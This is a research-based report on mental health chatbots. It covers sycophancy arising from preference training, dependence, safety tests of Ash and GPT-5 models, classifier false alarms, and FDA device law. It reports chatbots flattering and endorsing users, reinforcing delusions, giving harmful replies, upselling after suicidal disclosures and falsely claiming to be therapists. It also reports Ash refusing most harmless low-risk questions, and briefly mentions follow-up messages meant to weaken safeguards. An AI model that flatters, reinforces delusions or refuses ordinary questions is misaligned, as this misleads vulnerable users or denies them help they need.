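A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose that the agreeable reply wins 55% of otherwise equal comparisons. The usual method then gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by an exponential of this bonus divided by a setting, β, that controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, a model that began by agreeing half the time would have odds of

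$$1 \times e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$$

It would agree about 88% of the time. This shows how the preference can grow, not how often ChatGPT agrees, because real replies differ in many other ways and developers can penalise agreement or stop training early.

Raters also judge replies too early. Kirk and colleagues altered Llama's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, chatty and apparently invested in the user. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people wanted warmth. Kirk and colleagues suggest that relying on such early ratings may be why current models are so sociable and sycophantic.

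In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew. Friends may have seemed worse by comparison because they sometimes disagree or are busy. The difference is small, but it came from only three weeks of conversations every other day.

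### What users prefer and what experts notice

When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. The majority's choice seems to conflict with the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which people who used AI for support ranked honesty above warmth. Perhaps people want honesty but do not always notice when they aren't getting it.

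Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of who did what and why).

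The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more soothing. Replies in the friend role had more endorsement and less reframing than the default, while replies in the therapist role had the reverse. But 94 members of the public who compared replies rated the two roles about equally helpful (2.87 out of 4 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist). When they were asked to look for endorsement, they found only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

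The 60% figure is imprecise, with an interval from 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, so even experts find it hard to judge. Endorsement is also sometimes right, as when a user's boss really is stealing her wages. Chi and colleagues studied single replies to other people's problems and didn't measure effects on anyone's mood. Still, if raters often miss endorsement, training a model on their approval can't teach it to avoid endorsement, and a developer would have to measure it separately.

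### When frequent use becomes dependence

Dependence on a chatbot is better defined as needing it to cope than as using it often. A dependent person becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, or can't cut down when they want to. Fang and colleagues measured dependence similarly, asking participants about distress at separation and whether they felt they needed the chatbot. They used a separate scale for problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life.

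A man who has moved to a new city and knows nobody might talk to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every evening, partly to work out how to invite colleagues for a drink, and after two months see friends twice a week. By minutes, he would be among the heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial. If he can skip an evening without minding, he isn't dependent, and ChatGPT may well have helped him make friends. But if he now panics when it is down and can't answer a friend's text without asking it first, he has become dependent, even though he sees more people than before. His seeing friends shows that his use has not crowded out other people, but it doesn't show whether he needs the chatbot, and a company could not determine that from his usage logs.

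*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) supports this distinction. Its survey of companion chatbot users found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness, but it did find an indirect link through problematic use.

Kirk and colleagues tried to detect dependence as it formed by looking for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. However, 68% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time and 41% liked it less, so about 28% would have shown the pattern by chance if the two changes were unrelated. Much of the rise in wanting came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

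The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, this rose to about one more in every 11. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

Turning off a chatbot's memory probably wouldn't prevent attachment. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for five days. Changes in how close people felt to it came more from repeated use than from giving it personal information. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models seemed to know people better even without any memory of earlier conversations.

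### Whether purpose-built systems avoid these problems

Purpose-built systems need engaged users too. An app that people delete after two days can't help them, and a company that charges a subscription loses money when subscribers cancel. The strong bond Therabot's users reported may help people work on their problems, but it could also make an app harder to give up.

Rewarding clinicians' approval instead of users' could still give these systems an advantage. Chi and colleagues' results suggest that this could work, since the therapist role reduced endorsement without making the replies seem less helpful. But a short instruction to a general model was enough to produce that effect, so OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same. Clinicians' approval is also not a complete solution, because the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement.

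The available trials do not show whether purpose-built systems cause less dependence. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from a randomised trial that Flourish, a well-being app, helped students who were not patients. When asked about their experience of using it, 58% mentioned better overall well-being, but only 10% mentioned better social well-being. Ash's users left home slightly more often after four weeks, which is some evidence against social withdrawal, but that study had no control group. Slingshot could learn more by copying Zhao and colleagues' design and asking randomly chosen established users to stop using Ash for two weeks. If they missed Ash but coped, and saw their friends as much as before, that would be a good sign for their health, although Slingshot might welcome the result less because it needs users to return.

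## Responding to suicide risk, delusions and eating disorders

A chatbot can miss a person who is thinking of suicide, or treat someone who is safe as though they were in crisis. For example, a woman who writes "my brother killed himself ten years ago today" probably wants to talk about her brother. If the chatbot sends her a hotline number and won't discuss him, she loses the support she came for and may not bring him up again.

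A program could catch every suicidal user by answering every message with a crisis line, or avoid alarming anyone needlessly by never mentioning one. A good safety test therefore needs both dangerous and harmless messages. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of risky messages that a system flags, and specificity is the share of safe messages that it does not flag.

Failing to recognize that someone is suicidal is far worse than showing someone a crisis line number they don't need. But false alarms can also hurt people at risk. About a fifth of the distressed users Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed feared what might happen if they told a professional, and a chatbot that overreacts gives them a reason to hide things from it too.

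### Ash and GPT-5 on harmful requests

The most detailed safety comparison between a purpose-built system and general models comes from Ash's makers and their colleagues. In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on four published sets of messages, sending each message 100 times because a model's replies vary. GPT-4o graded the replies. The researchers switched off Ash's separate risk classifier, so they tested only its conversational model. They reached the GPT models through OpenAI's programming interface, which leaves out protections in the ChatGPT app such as rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

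Every model responded safely at least 98.9% of the time on two of the four sets, so those sets are now too easy to show differences between the models. A third set, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has ten requests on each of three subjects. GPT-4o rated a reply harmful if it could enable the dangerous behaviour or presented that behaviour as normal or good.

| Replies rated harmful | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
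|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance misuse | 9.9% | 31% | 54% | 45% |

Ash did much better on all three subjects. It also offered further material on the same topic in only 3% of replies, compared with 48% to 91% for the GPT models. The researchers then added a second message meant to weaken the safeguards. Ash's lead over GPT-5 widened on eating disorders and substance misuse but shrank on suicide and self-harm, where Ash's rate of harmful replies rose to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%.

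Both newer GPT models did worse than GPT-5, so a later version isn't necessarily safer. The exact figures for GPT-5.2 are doubtful because the significance tests printed beside them imply even higher rates. Ash would still have the advantage if those higher rates were correct.

### Declining to answer harmless questions

The fourth set has 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. Researchers first used the set on three chatbots in late 2024, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The very low-risk group includes questions such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Stamatis and colleagues counted how often each model answered directly.

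| Clinicians' risk rating | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 27% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Medium | 18% | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| High | 0% | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| Very high | 0.2% | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |

Ash was much more cautious with the high-risk questions, which is a strength, but it also declined to answer about 95% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky. In Stamatis and colleagues' own figures, GPT-5's direct answers fall steadily from 100% to zero as the risk rises, which seems to contradict their conclusion that Ash adjusts its directness to the risk better than a general model does. Ash answered fewer of the very low-risk questions than of the medium-risk ones, so its low overall rate of 11% comes largely from a general tendency to decline.

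The paper's abstract makes this harder to see because it counts harmless answers, such as telling someone a national statistic, as safety failures. It reports that on suicide and self-injury tests, Ash produced "enabling or harmful content" in 0.4% to 11.27% of cases and general models in 29.0% to 54.4%. The upper figures are the average rates of direct answers for Ash and GPT-5 across all 30 questions, including the harmless ones.

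Ash's caution may be justified, because people don't open a support app to look up statistics. Someone who asks it about suicide rates may have a personal reason, so asking why could be the better reply. The same behaviour would clearly be a failure in a general assistant used by students and journalists. Ash's caution is also hard to defend for some questions in the low-risk group, such as what to do about a friend who may be suicidal.

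A direct answer can be the safest reply even to a riskier question. The medium-risk group includes people asking for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, and a good reply would offer them advice. A count of direct answers includes both replies like these and answers to questions that should have been refused.

### Three misses in 20,000 conversations

Researchers write test messages, and real users may express themselves very differently. Stamatis and colleagues therefore also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, with the users' consent. The audit had four steps:

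1. A language model acting as a judge read every conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It flagged 800 conversations. One positive reading out of four was enough in the September batch, while the December batch needed three.
2. The researchers checked these against Ash's own classifier, which had caught 456 of them.
3. Clinical psychologists read the other 344 and found real risk in 80.
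4. In 77 of those 80, Ash's conversational model had given crisis resources without the classifier's help. In three it had not.

All three misses involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash got the user to agree to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm until it passed, and the user later left a grateful comment, so leaving out a hotline number isn't always bad care.

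The failure rate depends on which conversations the three misses are divided by:

$$\frac{3}{20{,}000} = 0.015\% \qquad \frac{3}{800} \approx 0.38\%$$

The first figure is small mostly because few conversations involve any danger. If Ash had never offered crisis resources, it would still have failed in only 2.7% of all conversations. That rate counts 536 failures, made up of the 456 conversations its classifier caught, assuming all of them involved real risk, and the 80 that the psychologists confirmed. The 0.38% figure is more informative, but it includes 264 flagged conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Leaving those out gives three in 536, or about 0.56%.

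Even this is a lower bound, because the psychologists read none of the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If a user hinted at self-harm and the judge missed it, the audit counted the conversation as safe. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help, but the sample would have to be large. If the psychologists had read 1,000 and found no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 58 conversations.

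The audit gives good reason to have two separate safeguards. Ash's classifier missed at least 80 conversations with real risk, about 15% of the 536. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm, and later used only the code. The classifier didn't respond to it, but the conversational model recognised it and gave crisis resources. The audit had no comparison group of ChatGPT conversations, and it didn't measure how often Ash showed crisis resources to people who didn't need them.

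### Why most alarms are false

When few messages show risk, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. For example, if 1 in 500 messages shows risk, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity that reads a million messages would correctly flag 1,900 and wrongly flag 19,960.

| | Messages showing risk | Safe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 19,960 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 978,040 |

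It misses 100 risky messages and raises 19,960 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is

$$\frac{1{,}900}{1{,}900 + 19{,}960} \approx 9\%$$

A second, slower check can help, which is why Ash's classifier has two stages. If the second stage discarded 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones, 998 false alarms and 1,805 true ones would remain. Precision would rise to 64%, but the number of missed messages would also rise, from 100 to 195.

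Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. A banner with a phone number barely inconveniences a user who is not at risk, so a developer can accept ten false alarms for every true one. If each alarm sent the police to someone's home, the same classifier would cause more than ten needless visits for every justified one, and some of those visits could do serious harm.

### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT

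Risk is rarer still in a general assistant, where most messages have nothing to do with mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

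The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) puts 0.15% of users at more than a million people. These figures are based on what people type, so they leave out suicidal users whose messages show no sign of it. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

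The psychosis estimate is especially sensitive to classifier errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged just one message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user had psychosis. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a great deal. At OpenAI's estimated rate for suicide, 1 message in 2,000, only about 2% of the alarms from the classifier in the earlier example would be right.

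OpenAI had already begun to change its safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company admitted that it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI was adjusting the classifier's thresholds and trying to make ChatGPT more reliable in long conversations. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks.

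The company then tested the updated model on difficult conversations, using an automated grader and a panel of clinicians.

| Subject | Replies that met OpenAI's guidelines, before and after the update | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% |

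The clinicians' results look more modest, although the clinicians compared the update with an older model. OpenAI used the same guidelines to teach the model and to grade it, so the automated scores mainly show that it learned them. It is harder to establish whether the guidelines describe good care, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

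OpenAI also estimates that the share of replies falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm dropped by 65% in everyday use. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It also doesn't report how often ChatGPT now treats safe users as if they were in crisis.

The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of an expert panel, gives some outside support to the claim that general assistants respond well when people disclose distress. It describes ChatGPT and Gemini as quick to respond and good at pointing people to reliable resources. This is compatible with the poor results Stamatis and colleagues found for GPT-5.1, because a model may respond well to someone who says they feel desperate and still answer a dangerous request from someone who mentions no distress.

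### Other systems built for mental health

Ash's low rate of harmful replies is weak evidence of how other purpose-built systems respond. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes an independent test of 29 public chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. The mental health chatbots responded inadequately to suicidal messages.

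Xiong and colleagues found that specialised research models such as SoulChat2 and Simpsybot were consistently worse than general models at recognising a crisis, judging its severity and deciding when to escalate. The specialised models tended to underestimate the danger. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old general model, was best at identifying the type of crisis, and GPT-5.1 was best at judging suicide risk. Most models of both kinds often classified violent thoughts as no crisis.

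Presenting a chatbot as a therapist gives even less assurance that it will respond safely to suicide risk. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* looked at companion apps and "psychologist" characters. Character.AI's psychologist asked good questions about the user's problem but did not provide crisis resources. Replika recommended a paid subscription immediately after the evaluator shared suicidal thoughts.

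These tests used different messages and standards, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. They do suggest that purpose-built systems differ from one another at least as much as they differ from general assistants. A user or hospital would learn more from a product's rates of missed danger and false alarms than from its category.

### Delusions and mania

Delusions are difficult for a chatbot because ordinary supportive behaviour can make them worse. If a man writes that he has slept two hours a night all week and is about to put his savings into an invention, most people's first instinct is to encourage him, which adds to his confidence and urgency if he is manic. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. It overlaps with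 sycophancy, but a reply that is kind and reasonable for most users can still worsen one person's illness.

To test for such loops, the researchers had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine general models, and another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

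Higher scores were worse, and they were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores rose as conversations went on, so a single-message test would miss much of the problem. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.0, followed by GPT-5 at 3.0. Anthropic's models had played the users and graded the replies, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's average rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

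These scores don't show how often such conversations go wrong in real life, because the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures. Pressing harder as the conversation went on could also explain part of the rise over time. The automated scores seem about as trustworthy as a clinician's, but clinicians agreed only modestly with each other. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.41, and the automated scores correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49. The study included no purpose-built systems. Psychologically healthy simulated users got less concerning replies. The same method could measure false alarms by counting how often a chatbot treats those users as ill.

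Elaine Shen and colleagues took a simpler approach in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. As NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* describes it, they wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as suspicion or grandiose beliefs, and paired each with a similar message without them. They sent all 158 once to each of three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated how appropriate each reply was without knowing which version had produced it. The messages without signs of psychosis are useful because a chatbot that treated every odd remark as psychosis could lose marks on them.

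All three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic messages. The researchers considered the rate unacceptable for clinical or public health use, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. GPT-5 did better than the free version. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* calls this difference notable because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor.

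The title of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, contains the study's most striking number. The study's statistical method produces odds ratios, so this is probably 26 times the odds rather than the rate. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were inappropriate, 26 times the odds would mean about 58% for psychotic ones, which is roughly 12 times the rate and still very bad.

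Subtle delusions may be the hardest to handle. Diel and colleagues describe a test in which chatbots reinforced delusions more when simulated users hinted at them than when the users stated them openly. OpenAI's published example of a good reply is to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, which almost anyone would recognise as a delusion. It is harder to help a user who has begun to suspect that a colleague's emails contain hidden messages, because colleagues do sometimes hint at things.

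### Eating disorders

Eating disorders have had less attention than suicide, and even Ash handled them less well. It gave harmful replies to 8.4% of the eating disorder requests, about 20 times its rate for suicide and self-harm, and the share of harmful replies rose to 18% after the second message. Ash's separate classifier screens only for suicide and self-injury, so it doesn't catch the conversational model's mistakes about eating disorders. OpenAI's October 2025 update did not include eating disorders among its main areas, which were psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance.

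Responding well is difficult partly because a dangerous request can be identical to an ordinary one. A request for a low-calorie meal plan might come from someone whose doctor has advised them to lose weight, or from someone with anorexia. Refusing everyone would fail many people to protect a few. A better chatbot would use what the person had already revealed, such as a very low weight or guilt about eating lunch, and ask a question if it was unsure. The eating disorder test that Stamatis and colleagues used can't measure this judgement because it contains no safe requests about food.

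Diel and colleagues cite an analysis of patients' conversations with a chatbot that also found a risk of harmful replies about eating disorders. But Therabot reduced weight concerns in people at high risk of an eating disorder, with staff monitoring the conversations. Chatbots may therefore help with these problems, but safeguards designed for suicide risk won't be enough.

### From harmful replies to harmed people

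Almost all of this evidence concerns what chatbots write. A review by Diel and colleagues, published in August 2026, found very little research on whether these replies harm people. It identified 119 articles on possible harms to mental health. Of the 29 that studied the use of chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages or cases. Seven articles covered "AI psychosis", the idea that chatbots can cause or worsen delusions. Six of those were purely conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbot replies.

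Tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person would ignore a bad reply, laugh at it or act on it. Among the review's articles on mental health support, the only survey of users suggested that harmful content was uncommon in regular use. The review deliberately left out research on benefits, so its 119 articles on harm don't show that chatbots do more harm than good. It also didn't assess the quality of the studies.

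Health records provide evidence closer to real outcomes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for cases where chatbot use appeared to have caused harm. *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (NR Times, 2026) reports that they mostly found worsened delusions, along with possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that some of the chatbots had reinforced false beliefs or encouraged self-harm.

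These cases involve real patients, which makes them more worrying than any benchmark score. But worsening psychosis may also lead a person to start talking to a chatbot all night, and a clinician's notes don't always show which came first. The search would also miss patients who never mentioned a chatbot and those whom a chatbot helped in ways nobody recorded. Lawsuits over users' deaths raise the same question of cause.

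Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to respond badly. They could instead ask patients to donate their chat histories, and compare the timing of particular replies with that of later changes in sleep, symptoms and hospital admissions. This would be weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but it could show whether the replies that clinicians rate as dangerous tend to come before people get worse.

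## When a chatbot counts as a medical device in the United States

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device under American law depends on what its maker intends it to do. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A chatbot can meet this definition without being part of a physical machine, and regulators then call it software as a medical device. Congress excluded some software from the definition, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease.

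A product's intended use is the purpose intended by whoever is legally responsible for its labelling, judged from outward evidence rather than private motives. In its briefing for a November 2025 advisory committee, FDA said this evidence can include the maker's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. The maker's statements usually matter most. If a company advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression, a line in the terms of service denying any medical purpose is unlikely to keep it outside device law.

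### Three levels of regulation

The FDA sorts health software into three levels of increasing risk. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation to the same committee, gave a mental health example of each.

| Level | Example | Consequence for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | An app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress and promote a positive outlook | Device law doesn't apply |
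| Device under enforcement discretion | An app that offers people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" when their anxiety rises | FDA could apply device rules but currently chooses not to |
| Regulated device | An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises | The maker must follow device rules, usually including FDA review before sale |

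A medical purpose doesn't always lead to active regulation. The "Skill of the Day" app is for people with a diagnosis, but FDA doesn't actively regulate it because it considers the risk low. FDA might regulate a chatbot that wrote a new exercise for every user, because a conversation is much less predictable than an app that offers one behavioural technique at a time.

FDA also has a general wellness policy, which it updated in January 2026. The policy covers low-risk products whose makers claim only wellness benefits. Claiming to help people relax or manage stress is a wellness claim, while claiming to treat an anxiety disorder is a medical one. The January changes mainly concerned wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, so they did little to clarify how the policy applies to chatbots.

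A chatbot's maker can easily satisfy the condition about claims by wording them carefully. The condition about risk is harder to meet because a user who opens an app to complain about work may mention suicide ten minutes later. When committee member Dr Torous asked Slingshot's Thomas Hull how the company separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices, before and during use, that Ash can't diagnose anyone and that users should pair it with professional care. These notices make the maker's intention clearer, but they don't change what users talk about in the app.

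### The same advice in three products

Suppose a woman describes her panic attacks to a chatbot, and it replies: "Breathe out for longer than you breathe in. Then write down what you're afraid will happen, and check tomorrow whether it did." The legal position depends on which product she is using:

- ChatGPT, judged by its maker's claims, isn't a device.
- An app sold for everyday stress can give the same reply as a general wellness product, as long as its risk is low.
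- A prescription app for panic disorder is a regulated device, and its maker needs FDA's authorisation before selling it.

The wellness app would move into the regulated category if its maker advertised it as a treatment for panic disorder, even if the software stayed the same. The reply would be just as helpful or harmful to the woman in all three cases, but only the prescription app's maker would have had to show the FDA that the product works.

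This gives companies an incentive to avoid claiming that their chatbots treat illness. A company that runs a good trial and wants to tell patients that its chatbot treats depression takes on the cost of authorisation, while a competitor with no trial can avoid that cost by promising "support". Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee that this was a grey area, in which companies market products one way and people use them as mental health tools.

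### Whether foreseeable use should count

Some critics want FDA to regulate chatbots based on how people predictably use them. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, asked the committee to treat AI companions as devices because many young people with chronic illnesses rely on them for mental health support. Two academics, Dr Agnew and Dr Ong, said that people widely use general models for the same purpose and that these models have given unsafe replies to messages about suicide and delusions.

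FDA might be able to argue that some general assistants are devices without waiting for a new law, since design and distribution already count as evidence of intent. The argument is stronger for today's general assistants than for most products that people use in unexpected ways. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many ChatGPT users are suicidal and has worked with clinicians, so it knows that people bring these problems to ChatGPT.

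A 2021 amendment to the federal rule on intended use suggests that argument would be weak if it relied only on what the company knows. Under the amendment, FDA can't treat a company as intending a new use of an authorised device solely because the company knows that clinicians use it that way. The amendment doesn't settle the question, because general assistants aren't authorised devices and most of their users aren't clinicians.

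Classifying chatbots by their design could also discourage safety work. If training ChatGPT to recognise suicidal users made it a medical device, OpenAI would have a reason to avoid that training.

The main defence of the current approach is that companies and regulators can apply a test based on a product's claims. FDA can read an advertisement and decide whether it promises to treat depression. It would be much harder to decide how many people must confide in a general assistant before it becomes a device. People also ask search engines about their symptoms and write about their depression in diaries. If foreseeable use were enough to make a product a device, a general assistant might need evidence for every illness its users mention, and its maker might respond by stopping it from discussing illness at all.

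If a chatbot tells a user that it can treat her depression, but its maker's website makes no such promise, it is unclear whether FDA should attribute the claim to the maker. Agnew and Ong told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

The claims test is a reasonable way to decide which products need proof that they treat a disease, but it works poorly for deciding which ones need to respond safely to a suicidal person, because that depends on who uses them. Lawmakers could require safe responses without making every general assistant go through device review.

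### Routes to authorisation

A company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment begins by defining its intended use and its indications, meaning the condition and the patients it is for. FDA places devices in three classes. Class I devices carry the lowest risk and are generally exempt from review before sale. For the others, the usual routes are:

1. **510(k) clearance.** The company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, known as a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions.
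2. **De Novo classification.** If the product is new but carries low to moderate risk, the company asks FDA to create a category for it. FDA usually attaches special controls, such as requirements for clinical data, software testing and warnings. Later products can then use the first one as a predicate.
3. **Premarket approval.** For a high-risk device, the company must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness, without relying on a predicate.

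A chatbot that treats depression on its own would probably need De Novo classification, because the existing category for computerised behavioural therapy covers products used alongside supervised care. Conversation generated by software also raises safety questions that fixed lessons don't. At the committee meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that 510(k) was inappropriate for such products and that either of the other routes should require randomised trials.

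However, a product that uses a language model can still get 510(k) clearance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared by this route in December 2025. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions and a clinician supervises. Psychotherapy is harder to divide this way because the conversation is a large part of the treatment.

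Breakthrough designation can speed up any of these routes. FDA grants it to certain devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, and the maker gets priority review and more contact with the agency. The maker must still show that the device meets the requirements for authorisation. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* reports that two companies advertise this designation for chatbots with narrow medical uses, but that it doesn't guarantee authorisation. As of November 2026, FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health care.

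### Changes after authorisation

The maker of an authorised product normally needs further review before making a change that could significantly affect the product's safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for chatbots, whose underlying models may change several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for certain changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

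For example, a company might plan to replace its language model every year. The protocol could require the new version to detect at least as many suicidal messages as the old one, and to raise no more false alarms, before any patient uses it. If the new version failed this test, the company would keep the old one.

Such a plan works best when the company controls the change. If a supplier updates the underlying model without notice, the chatbot's behaviour could change before anyone runs the tests. Guerrieri also asked how specific a plan for generative AI can be. A promise to "improve empathy" could cover almost any change, while a list of permitted wording would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

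### What earlier digital therapeutics had to prove

A digital therapeutic is software that treats a diagnosed condition. By November 2025, FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, including both digital therapeutics and diagnostic tools. The therapeutics treat conditions such as insomnia, depression and opioid use disorder, and most need a prescription. Later authorisations include Motivista, which isn't conversational and which FDA cleared in July 2026 to treat the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lack of motivation (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*).

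FDA expects these products to be tested in well-controlled trials that enroll the patients who will use them and measure outcomes that matter to those patients. Because people in mental health studies often improve on a placebo, the trials typically compare the product with a sham app or an active alternative. FDA wants the two groups' experience to match in time spent, ease of use, visual design and everything else except the therapy itself. This is a much stricter comparison than the waitlist in the Therabot trial.

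A convincing sham chatbot is difficult to design. Designers can replace a scripted app's therapy exercises with trivia and keep everything else the same, but a friendly conversation about trivia may also improve someone's mood, as might having something to talk to at night. A therapy chatbot could therefore help its users and still do no better than its sham. Similarly, in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, personal advice did no better than a chat about hobbies. Such a result would be useful to a regulator deciding whether the therapy works, but might matter less to a patient choosing between the chatbot and nothing.

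Critics say the FDA has sometimes been too lenient. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the committee that the agency had cleared earlier digital devices on limited evidence.

Authorisation can also help a product get insurance coverage. Under a rule for 2025, Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, pays for computerised behavioural therapy devices that FDA has authorised in the relevant category. By late 2025, officials were working to expand this coverage. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H told the committee that insurers favoured FDA-cleared prescription products and did not yet cover fully standalone conversational tools. Insurers also worried that people stop using most digital tools quickly, and that generative ones may keep people engaged without helping them get better.

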